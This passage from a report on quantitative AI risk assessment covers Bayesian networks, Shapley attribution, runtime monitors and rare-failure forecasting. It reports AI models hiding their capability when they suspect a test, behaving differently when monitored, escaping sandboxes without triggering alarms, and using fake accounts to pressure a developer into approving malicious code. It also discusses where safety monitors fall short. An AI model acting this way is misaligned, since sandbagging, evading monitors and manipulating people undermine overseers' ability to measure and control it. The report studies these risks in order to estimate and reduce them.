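The score works like the capability node in the running example, because a more capable AI model raises several probabilities at once. To represent the best systems of late 2025, the team set the two benchmark nodes to levels matching 55 percent of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench, then calculated the other nodes by Monte Carlo simulation.

When a new AI model comes out, an analyst can enter its score and get a new estimate within minutes, whereas collecting the human experts' estimates for this one scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. But once a model solves every task, a more capable successor gets the same score, and the estimate stops rising. The experts' mapping from scores to attacks may also need revision, and a new score provides no information about that.

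SaferAI's network supports little of the backward reasoning that distinguishes Bayesian networks from ordinary simulations. The team calls it "somewhat underparameterized", meaning that it doesn't contain enough probabilities to answer every question. For example, it can't show how success at one step changes the probability of success at another. The simplification is sensible for estimating total risk, which is all the team needed. But Jackson and colleagues cite the network as a demonstration of their method, even though it mostly works in one direction.

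### Which factor caused the increase?

SaferAI uses the network to work out where additional risk comes from, using a method called Shapley attribution. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. The analyst changes the factors one at a time, records how much risk each change adds, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the amounts for each factor.

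In the running example, the new model's release doubles both the success rate of the third step and the loss per success, so the expected loss rises from $24 million to $96 million. If the analyst changes the success rate first, that change adds $24 million and the change in loss per success adds $48 million. In the opposite order, the amounts are reversed. Averaging the two orders gives each factor $36 million, or half of the increase. SaferAI uses logarithms, which give the same shares in any order.

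In SaferAI's ransomware model, the late-2025 systems raise the chance of a successful attack mostly through privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains wider permissions on a computer. Lateral movement, the spread from one computer to others, contributes little. For a hypothetical system that solves every benchmark task, the steps contribute more evenly. Across its nine models, SaferAI finds the most AI uplift in three of 14 types of attack step: getting into the network, running malicious code, and causing the final damage.

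A related measure identifies bottlenecks, the steps where attackers are most likely to fail, by dividing the logarithm of each step's success probability by the sum of the logarithms for all steps.

| Share of the difficulty | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25% | 33% |
| Step 2 | 33% | 43% |
| Step 3 | 43% | 24% |

The third step goes from the hardest to the easiest. SaferAI found a similar reversal, in which privilege escalation was harder than lateral movement for attackers without AI but easier for attackers with late-2025 AI. In the running example, halving the success rate of any step halves the loss, so defenders do better to target the step that is cheapest to defend than to rely on this ranking.

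### The case for asking about the total instead

Critics of SaferAI's approach think asking experts directly about the yearly damage would be more accurate. Like the forecasts of catastrophe in section 5, the experts' answers could allow for reactions that the network leaves out, such as attackers rushing to use a profitable attack, governments intervening, or defences improving (SaferAI holds defences constant).

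The critics also argue that narrow questions can make experts seem to agree more than they do. Two experts could accept every number in the running example, and therefore the resulting loss of $24 million, but expect different changes later. One might expect early successes to attract three times as many attempts, which would raise the loss to $72 million, while the other might expect defenders to halve the success rate of the second step, which would lower it to $12 million. The network would not show this disagreement because nobody asked the experts about those changes.

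SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that those who answer a broad question may each have a different attack in mind. It cites studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting a question into parts improved estimates, but concedes that these may not apply to its models. A direct estimate also wouldn't show which safeguard to choose.

Both sides have a point. A practical test would be to have the same experts estimate the total before they see the network's result. If the two figures differ by a factor of five, the experts can explain what the network leaves out, or find the mistake in their own estimate. SaferAI would like to do this but hasn't had enough of the experts' time.

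### How much better is a network?

Jackson and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks can give meaningful results when data are scarce. They cite networks that researchers have built with few records to study ecology, ship collisions and accidents that spread from one chemical tank to the next. These precedents are relevant, but the layout of a chemical plant changes far more slowly than an AI model or the people misusing it.

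When data are scarce, the result also depends on the prior. If the analyst in the running example had given high capability a probability of 10 percent instead of 50, the estimate after a pass would have been 0.069 instead of 0.169. From the same test result, an analyst with the lower prior would calculate an expected loss of $28 million, and one with the higher prior $68 million. Further evidence would bring their estimates closer, but a new AI model may undergo only a few relevant tests before release.

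Updating doesn't require a network either. An analyst could simulate 100,000 AI systems with the same probabilities, including a test result for each, and discard every run in which the system failed the test. About 50,000 runs would remain, with an average success rate of 0.169, and 40,000 of them would have high capability. But a network shows the assumptions about dependence and makes it practical to combine many pieces of evidence.

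Large networks are less practical because a node's probability table grows exponentially with its number of parents. A node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ rows, which is 8 rows for three parents and 1,024 for ten. In the phishing case, the node for the increase in volume has four states. If it had four parents with four states each, its table would need 256 rows with three probabilities per row, or 768 numbers. SaferAI's experts each gave 50 sets of estimates for the entire network. Analysts can replace a table with a rule, such as an OR gate, but this means assuming how the parents combine.

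Arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop. In their report on the workshop, Jackson and colleagues list this among the method's limitations because it rules out direct feedback. For example, successful attacks attract more attackers, who make more attempts, which lead to more successes. Drawing this cycle as a loop would make each quantity depend on itself, leaving no place to start the calculation. Networks with separate nodes for each time step avoid the problem but need more probability tables.

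Updating changes the probabilities in a network but not its list of nodes and states. Suppose investigators count 12 successes in 200 attempts, which matches the original success rate of 0.06. The network predicts about 42 successes if capability is high and about one if it is low. The probability of exactly 12 is about 3 in a billion in the high state and 4 in a billion in the low state, so both descriptions are plainly wrong. But Bayes' rule only compares the two states with each other, and it gives high capability a probability of 37 percent, which looks like ordinary uncertainty. The analyst has to check separately how well each state predicted the count to find the problem, and then add a state in between to fix it.

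A missing node can be even more misleading. The bypass around the second and third steps would produce about 30 successes a year. Without a node for the bypass, the network would attribute those successes to high capability with near certainty and predict 42 successes the following year. More data would raise the probability it assigns to this wrong explanation.

### Tests that the AI model recognises

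A Bayesian network must specify how a test result relates to capability. Evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can change that relationship without changing the capability.

Suppose high-capability systems suspect a test half the time and always hide their ability when they do. Their pass rate falls from 80 to 40 percent, while low-capability systems still pass 20 percent of the time. After a failure, the probability of high capability is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 43 percent, and the correct estimate of the success rate is about 0.093. An analyst who used the old table would get 0.047 and put the expected loss at $19 million instead of $37 million.

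| High-capability systems that pass | Success rate after a pass | Success rate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.169 | 0.047 |
| 40% | 0.142 | 0.093 |
| 20% | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| 10% | 0.074 | 0.114 |

At 20 percent the test is worthless, because both kinds of system pass equally often. Below that, failing the test is a bad sign.

Repeating the test makes the mistake worse. After three failures in a row, the old table gives a success rate of about 0.009. The correct figure is about 0.067 if the system decides separately each time whether to hide its ability, and higher if it behaves the same way every time.

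Such a table could already be out of date for current AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how it behaves. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

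The 96 percent can't go straight into the table, because a model that suspects a test may not behave differently in it. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them. An analyst could easily take the wrong conditional probability from the same article. In the least protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, Mythos 5.2 got out without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts. But it refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16 percent of runs. The analyst would use 45 percent if the risk model assumes that attackers have removed the refusals, and 16 percent otherwise.

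A Bayesian network is well suited to evidence with two possible explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 used fake accounts during an AISI test to press a real developer to approve malicious code, and the dispute that followed. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have realised that they were being evaluated.

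A Bayesian network can represent improved training and suspicion of a test as two parents of the same node, good behaviour in the test. Assume that each has a 50 percent chance of being true, independently of the other, and that a model behaves well in 90 percent of tests if either or both are true and in 30 percent if neither is. Observing good behaviour then raises the probability of improved training from 50 to 60 percent. If evaluators also learn that the model suspected a test, the probability falls back to 50 percent, because a model that suspects a test is equally likely to behave well with or without improved training. If they learn instead that it suspected nothing, the probability rises to 75 percent.

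Statisticians call this explaining away, and neither a heatmap nor an ordinary fault tree can represent it. The network also shows how much less informative a test becomes when the model suspects it is being tested. If the prior probability of suspicion were 96 percent, good behaviour would raise the probability of improved training only from 50 to 51 percent.

Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss as evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reran the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sound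 advice because a model that finds poor reasons for calling its victims simulated could do the same outside a test.

An analyst most needs to know how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this. Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice by the model in 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. It did not establish how far, or in which direction, those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

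That gap would matter a great deal in the running example. Suppose awareness affected 43 percent of the tests of high-capability systems. If those systems hid their ability every time, the correct success rate after a failure would be 0.089. If they tried harder and always passed, it would be 0.031. Evaluators could narrow this range by comparing a model's results on the same tasks when it suspects it is being tested and when it doesn't, but they would have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

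## Risk estimates that change over time

A risk assessment describes the situation on one date, and it becomes less accurate as the situation changes. In the running example, attackers succeed at a rate of 12 a year. Suppose that rate doubles every six months, so that after t years it is 12 × 4ᵗ. The number of successes in the first year is then:

∫₀¹ 12 × 4ᵗ dt = 12 × (4 − 1) / ln 4 ≈ 26

Victims lose $52 million from 26 incidents at $2 million each, instead of the $24 million estimated in the assessment for 12 incidents. By the end of the year, incidents are occurring at a rate of 48 a year, four times the assessed rate.

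More generally, if the rate doubles every D months and analysts review it every T months, the rate just before a review is 2^(T/D) times the last estimate. The number of successes between reviews is (2^(T/D) − 1) / ((T/D) × ln 2) times the predicted number. With a doubling time of six months, the errors are:

| Time between reviews | Final rate, relative to estimate | Successes, relative to prediction |
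|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| 3 months | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| 6 months | 2.00 | 1.44 |
| 12 months | 4.00 | 2.16 |

To keep the rate within a factor k of the latest estimate, analysts need a review interval of

T ≤ D × log₂ k − L

where L is the time they take to turn evidence into a finished estimate. SaferAI's experts took eight weeks for one scenario. With that delay, an analyst who accepts an error of up to a factor of 2 has to finish a review about every four months. For a factor of 1.5, the interval is less than two months, which is shorter than the assessment itself.

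Reviews also cost money. Suppose each costs C, the yearly loss grows by g dollars per year, and an up-to-date estimate would prevent a share s of the unforeseen loss. If reviews are T years apart and T is small, the combined cost of reviews and outdated estimates is about C/T + sgT/2 a year, which is lowest at T = √(2C/(sg)). In the example, g starts at about $33 million. If a review costs $100,000 and s is 10 percent, the best interval is about three months.

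These formulas assume smooth growth, but a new model can raise the risk suddenly. The release in the running example raises the expected loss from $24 million to $96 million a year. If it falls at a random point between quarterly reviews, the old estimate stays in use for six weeks on average, and expected losses during that time exceed the estimate by $9 million. With yearly reviews, the excess is $36 million. A developer knows its own release dates, so it can avoid this delay by assessing the model before release.

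### Dynamic Bayesian networks

Between reviews, analysts can adjust a risk estimate for the time since it was made. One way to do this is with a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats a Bayesian network at every time step and adds arrows from each step to the next. The state is the quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as an AI model's capability. A transition table gives the probability of each state at the next step, given the current state. An observation table gives the probability of each test result in each state.

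If z is the state and y the observation, the calculation alternates between prediction and correction:

Predict: P(zₜ₊₁ | y₁, …, yₜ) = Σ P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ) × P(zₜ | y₁, …, yₜ), summed over the states zₜ

Correct: P(zₜ₊₁ | y₁, …, yₜ₊₁) ∝ P(yₜ₊₁ | zₜ₊₁) × P(zₜ₊₁ | y₁, …, yₜ)

In the earlier network, a failed test reduced the probability of high capability to 20 percent and the expected loss to $19 million a year. Suppose a low-capability system has a 20 percent chance each quarter of becoming highly capable, through an update or better tools, and never loses that capability. Without further tests, the probability of high capability rises to 36 percent after one quarter and 67 percent after a year. The expected loss is then $57 million a year, while the static network would still give $19 million.

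New tests bring the estimate down again. If the system fails the same test every quarter, the probability of high capability settles at about 8 percent, because the system could change in any quarter. In a static network, repeated failures would push the probability towards zero.

The 20 percent is an assumption, and there may be only a handful of past releases to base it on. With 5 percent a quarter, the expected loss a year after the failed test is $31 million. Ordinary dynamic networks also assume that the next state depends only on the current one. This assumption poorly describes a developer that releases models on a schedule, unless the analyst adds the time since the last release to the state.

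The transition table also usually stays the same from step to step, even though trends in AI progress have changed before. An analyst can add a hidden node for slow or fast progress, but the model, like a dynamic fault tree, still includes only what someone has thought of.

### CENTRY: a network that watches a deployed system

Software designers traditionally estimate risk before a system runs. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) reviews programs that adjust their own settings during operation and finds that they rarely factor estimated risk into how they adapt. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes re-estimating an AI system's risk after every interaction and changing its configuration when the estimate gets too high.

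CENTRY is a dynamic Bayesian network with four hidden states. One changes quickly and describes the current interaction between the AI system and its surroundings. The other three change slowly and represent the risk from the system's data, its hardware and the model itself. The monitor observes only what the system receives and what it does, and repeats four operations:

1. It predicts the next interaction.
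2. It measures surprise, defined as −ln p, where p is the probability it had given to what actually happened.
3. It infers the hidden states and converts each slow state into a risk rating between 0 and 1.
4. It chooses an intervention if a rating exceeds its threshold, then updates its own model.

Each of the three sources has a risk budget, the most risk its operator will accept from it. Banerjee and Raju check each source separately because one can exceed its share even when the total is within budget.

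In their example, an AI assistant answers clinicians' questions about medication. When asked about taking two drugs together, it replies that no special review or monitoring is needed. The monitor had assigned a 4 percent probability to such confident, unsourced answers, so the surprise is 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5. The data rating is 0.977, above its limit of 0.3, while the hardware and model ratings are within their limits. The monitor disables an unreliable source of documents and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. It then predicts that the data rating will fall to 0.02.

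Banerjee and Raju chose the values for the inferred states and the intervention's effect to illustrate the calculation, and they report no experimental validation. The predicted rating falls to 0.02 because they assume the intervention shifts the hidden state by −0.55. Without that shift, the rating would be 0.78.

Surprise also doesn't reliably indicate harm, as the paper acknowledges, because an unusual answer can be harmless and a harmful one can be routine. If the monitor learned to assign a 40 percent probability to confident, unsourced answers, another such answer would have a surprise of only 0.9. Interventions therefore depend on the ratings rather than on surprise. But a rating in the example is the probability that a hidden variable is above zero, which becomes an estimate of harm only after someone calibrates it against real outcomes.

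Most of the paper consists of mathematical guarantees, and each holds only under stated conditions.

| Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Risks stay within budget over a fixed period, with a chosen probability | Accurate estimates of the chance of exceeding each budget, and interventions that can keep it low enough |
| Ratings approach the true risks | Each risk follows from its hidden state, the inference eventually recovers that state, and the rating is correctly calibrated |
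| Mistaken starting beliefs fade | Differences between beliefs shrink at each transition, and new observations do not widen them |
| The average delay in detecting a lasting shift is limited | Simple linear dynamics, and a monitor that knows the new drift from the moment it begins |
| False alarms are rare | A stable baseline with normally distributed variation, and a threshold well above it |
| Risk returns to near its budget after an alarm | Interventions reduce the excess on average at every step |

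The condition for detecting a shift is especially restrictive because it requires the new drift to be known in advance, which is most of what the monitor is meant to detect. The budget guarantee is also demanding. Suppose an operator wants a 95 percent chance that all three risks stay within budget for ten steps. Dividing the 5 percent allowance equally among the 30 combinations of risk and step leaves 0.17 percent for each, so the guarantee fails if the probability estimates could be too low by more than 0.17 percentage points. Confirming that a probability is below 0.17 percent takes about 1,800 independent trials without a violation, and the true risks are hidden in this setting.

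A developer could test CENTRY, as Banerjee and Raju propose, by degrading the data, the hardware or the model and checking whether the corresponding rating rises. Until someone does this, CENTRY is a detailed design with no evidence that it works in practice.

### Monitoring average risk with few labels

Statistical monitors measure how often the system fails and raise an alarm when the failure rate has probably passed a limit. They can work with much weaker assumptions because they do not identify the cause of a problem. But someone has to decide whether each output was a failure, and human reviewers can label only a small sample.

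One solution is to have another AI model label many more outputs and use the human labels to correct its bias. Suppose the model labels 5 percent of a large sample as harmful. In a smaller sample that people have also checked, the model labels 4 percent as harmful and people label 6 percent as harmful. The corrected estimate is 5 + (6 − 4) = 7 percent. The method works even if the model labels poorly, but more accurate labels make the estimate more precise.

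Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply this correction to the running risk, the average expected loss since deployment:

R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t

One method calculates an upper bound on the risk before deployment and a lower bound on the average risk since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance. The lower bound is valid at all steps simultaneously, so checking it every day does not raise the overall chance of a false alarm above the chosen limit.

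In a test with a language model that answered questions, Zhang and colleagues introduced harder questions at step 200. They had one human label and 15 unlabelled answers per step. The true running risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, or about step 450 with the best AI judge, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels. These gains are useful, but the delay was still long, and by default the experiments allowed up to a 25 percent chance of a false alarm. A stricter limit on false alarms would delay the alarm further.

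*Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports a similar improvement with occasional labels, in a test on forest cover data.

A long good record can also delay an alarm when a monitor averages failures over all past steps. Suppose a system fails 5 percent of the time for 300 steps, then 15 percent of the time, and the limit for the running average is 7.5 percent. The average of the true failure rates passes the limit after 100 steps at the higher rate. If the good period had lasted 3,000 steps, passing the limit would take 1,000 steps at the higher rate. Developers who use such a monitor should therefore restart the average after each update.

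Other monitors examine each output while the AI model is still writing it. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a second model to score the text for safety and raise an alarm when the score drops below a threshold. They use labelled examples to set the threshold so that it limits either false alarms or missed detections. To keep the average false alarm rate at 5 percent with 99 safe examples, for instance, they would choose the highest threshold that flags at most four of them.

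The results depended heavily on the scoring model. One trained to detect harm word by word caught nearly all harmful outputs in its test. A general-purpose safety model caught less than 80 percent on conversations in which people had tried to provoke bad behaviour. The guarantee also holds only if the examples come from the same distribution as real use, which an update or a new group of users can change. It therefore limits errors under known conditions, whereas Zhang and colleagues try to detect changes in those conditions.

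### From a small test to a billion requests

Monitoring starts after deployment, which is too late for a failure that a developer cannot allow even once. Even if a system handles 1,000 test requests before deployment without a failure, its failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent by the rule in the first section, or about 300 failures in 100,000 requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same test by measuring near misses. An AI model gives varying answers to the same request, so each request has some probability, often tiny, of producing a harmful answer. They estimate this probability p for every test request and use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict the worst request in a much larger set:

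1. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare they are.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in deployment.

On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 4.5 and then about 3.4, so the worst request in 100,000 should have a chance of about 1 in 2,400.

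Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the true chance for the worst request in 1,000 were 1 in 2.5 million, the prediction for the worst in 100,000 would be 1 in 12,500. A 2.5-fold error in the test becomes a 5-fold error in the forecast.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024 with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the numbers of requests they tried, 72 percent of the forecasts were that close, and 34 percent of all forecasts were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests produced forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

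The average error across all sizes was a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method is therefore better for predicting whether rare failures are likely to appear than how often they will occur.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

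The forecasts covered increases of up to a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion in deployment is a millionfold increase, and the straight line might not hold that far. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their requests to the model. If 1 percent of a million requests used a new trick that worked once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one failure from that trick would be 63 percent, and a forecast based on the old requests would not include this risk.

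### What a clean record proves after an update

A developer who uses a model's good record as evidence about its successor can get a badly misleading estimate by simply adding up the requests from both versions. If the old version handled 100,000 requests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 33,000. If an update raises the rate to 1 in 500, that limit is too low for the new version by a factor of 67.

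In conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, the analyst states how much confidence the old record justifies. A single statement is enough, such as 90 percent confidence that the new version fails no more than once in 10,000 requests, so the analyst does not have to choose a full probability distribution for the failure rate. The method then finds the distribution consistent with this statement that gives the least reassuring result.

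Let θ be the initial confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let b be a less strict limit that the developer has to meet. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and just above b otherwise. After n independent requests without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than b is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With ε at 1 in 10,000 and b at 1 in 1,000, the clean record needed for 99 percent confidence is:

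| Initial confidence in the new version | Requests without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2,700 |
| 80% | 3,600 |
| 50% | 5,100 |

The record from before a change affects the result only through the initial confidence, θ. A developer that has corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions might keep θ at 90 percent, while one that has retrained the model should probably start much lower. If ε and b are equal, the formula returns θ however many requests succeed, because the worst case puts the failure rate so close to the limit that successful requests give no evidence of which side it is on.

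For very strict failure limits, no feasible operating record is long enough to show that a system meets them. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites limits of 1 failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and 1 in a billion flight hours for aircraft. An assessor who starts with no confidence that the system meets its limit needs about 30,000 items for the robot, but 3 billion flight hours for the aircraft, to reach 95 percent confidence. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months has even less time to build a record.

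### When to start again

He and colleagues define residual risk as the average failure rate over the situations that a system will meet. That average depends on both the system and its environment, so a change in either can invalidate the estimate. A developer could reasonably start a fresh assessment when any of the following happens:

- It releases a new model, connects new tools, allows more computing time per answer, or removes a safeguard.
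- New groups of users arrive, or people begin using the model for something outside the assessed scenarios.
- A monitor raises an alarm, or incidents exceed a number set in advance.
- Investigators find a harmful route that is missing from the risk model, even if it has caused only one minor incident.
- The maximum review interval has passed.

Incident counts alone are a slow trigger. In the running example, the old model leads to an average of three successes a quarter. If they occur independently, a trigger of eight or more gives a false alarm in about 1 percent of quarters. When the new model doubles the rate, the count reaches eight in only 26 percent of quarters, so the trigger would probably not fire in the first two quarters. A fourfold increase would set it off 91 percent of the time. For a doubling, the new model's release is a much better trigger.

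Monitors are best at detecting changes in the rate of frequent, minor failures, and that rate can move in the opposite direction from the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an update halves the share of mildly harmful answers from 2 to 1 percent, but also adds a tool that creates a 1 in a billion chance of disaster per request. At a million requests a day, a disaster would occur about once every three years. Reviewers who check 10,000 random requests a month would see the improvement clearly, but their sample for a whole year would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a disaster.

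Giving disasters more weight in the running risk makes changes in ordinary losses harder to detect and adds no information about a disaster that has never happened. The monitor designed by Zhang and colleagues requires losses between 0 and 1. If a $1 billion disaster counts as 1, an ordinary $2 million loss counts as 0.002, and the monitor would need a huge number of labels to detect that such losses had doubled. It is more practical to use separate monitors for minor failures and have analysts revise a scenario or fault tree for the disaster after each trigger.

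Minor failures are a useful warning of a disaster when both share a cause. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that needs a fourth step, doubling the number of ordinary successes also doubles the catastrophic risk, provided the fourth step is no harder than before.

Operating records are least reliable when people react to the system. He et al. distinguish conditions that do not depend on the AI system, such as the weather, from human behaviour that changes in response to it. Past averages can be a fair guide to the weather, but for human behaviour He et al. suggest assessing a reasonable worst case, since a year without attacks by a particular route may only mean that nobody has tried it yet.

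## Attackers who respond and safeguards that erode

Suppose the attackers in the running example have two routes to their goal and split their 200 attempts a year evenly between them. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.06 on either route, so there are 12 successes a year. The developer then closes one route completely. A static model drops the 100 attempts on that route and predicts 6 successes. But if every attacker moves to the open route, there are still 12 successes.

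If a share s of the blocked attackers switch to the other route, 6 + 6s attacks succeed each year instead of 12. Each success costs $2 million, so closing the route saves $12 million × (1 − s) a year. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year is worth buying only if fewer than 58 percent of the blocked attackers switch. Past data on the two routes are of little help in estimating s, because nobody had a reason to switch while both were open.

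Standard tools for cyber risk have the same gap. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) estimates how often attackers strike, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be. Jackson and colleagues note that such frameworks were designed for human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

The US government ran into this problem in 2006, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might use. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008), dozens of experts estimated the probability that terrorists would choose a particular target, choose a particular agent, acquire it, and so on through a long event tree. The model multiplied these probabilities, combined them with the estimated casualties, and ranked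 the agents by risk.

In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the deficiencies. Some were mathematical errors, but the more basic objection was that the experts had treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like earthquakes. For decisions this complex, the committee wrote, the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee also wanted DHS to drop the part of the tree that covered repeated attacks, because every assumption in the model would change after a first attack.

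Parnell and four other members of the committee illustrated the objection with the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to aircraft as the weapon, and multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is only partly convincing. With 100 possible targets and 10 possible weapons, all equally likely, terrorists have a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing any given combination, but the probabilities of all 1,000 combinations still add up to 1. Small products mislead an analyst who discards them one at a time. Adding them up still doesn't account for how the probabilities shift when the defender protects something.

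The committee asked DHS to explore other models in addition to event trees, including a three-level model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender reacts with whatever the investment has made available.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorists and natural or engineered systems. Intelligence agencies also watch terrorists continuously, which gives analysts a basis for their estimates.

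Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. (Brown had sat on the committee, and Cox is the critic of heatmaps from section 2.) They first imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work, and picks the third. In this example, the attacks ranked highest will not happen, whatever ranking the experts produce.

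Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker can afford one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance, and a success kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or the deaths from either attack to 200,000. An ordinary analysis predicts attack B and spends the whole budget on it. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack would work. Brown and Cox's figures give these expected deaths:

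| What the attacker can check beforehand | All protection on B | Protection split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the least bad worst case, which here means splitting the budget. But the example is a weaker argument against using probabilities than they suggest. If the attacker can check either nothing or only B, splitting is better when the defender thinks the chance that the attacker can check B is above 62.5 percent. The analyst can therefore use probabilities as long as they cover what the attacker might learn. By the same reasoning, an AI model that made such checks easier would change the best defence even if it did not change either success rate.

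Their last example concerns past attacks.

| Successes | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who has only the bottom row will conclude that attack A is four times as likely to succeed as B, and will defend against A. If all the attackers then switch to B, the defender will expect 11 percent of attacks to succeed. The success rates for the two groups imply 49 percent, up from 29 percent before the defence. The case is somewhat contrived, since elite attackers who knew that B nearly always worked would presumably be using it already unless it cost them much more. The 91 percent success rate also comes from only 11 attacks. Still, the example is a good reason for AI incident databases to record how skilled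 the attackers were.

Ezell answered that Brown and Cox had "repackaged" limitations that he and his co-authors had already identified. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that he had not refuted any of their technical points. By then the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. An event tree can include attackers' choices if it has a separate set of probabilities for every defence the analyst is considering, rather than one fixed set estimated before anybody has chosen a defence. But neither an event tree nor a panel of experts provides a way to work out how the probabilities change from one defence to the next.

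### Modelling the attacker's decision

Adversarial risk analysis provides one. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe it as a way for one side to make its own decision while modelling the other side's. (Banks was also on the 2008 committee.) When the attacker can see the defence before acting, the defender chooses the safeguard d with the highest expected benefit:

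d* = arg max Σₐ Σₛ u(d, a, s) × p(s | d, a) × π(a | d)

Here a is the attack, s is the outcome, u is the benefit to the defender, and p is the probability of an outcome given the safeguard and the attack. These are the ordinary inputs of a risk analysis. The new one is π(a | d), the probability that the attacker chooses attack a after seeing safeguard d, and the defender obtains it by simulation:

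1. Assign probability distributions to what the attacker wants and to the attacker's beliefs about each attack's chances.
2. Draw one set of wants and beliefs at random.
3. Find the attack that would serve this attacker best against safeguard d.
4. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is its probability.
5. Do the same for every other safeguard.

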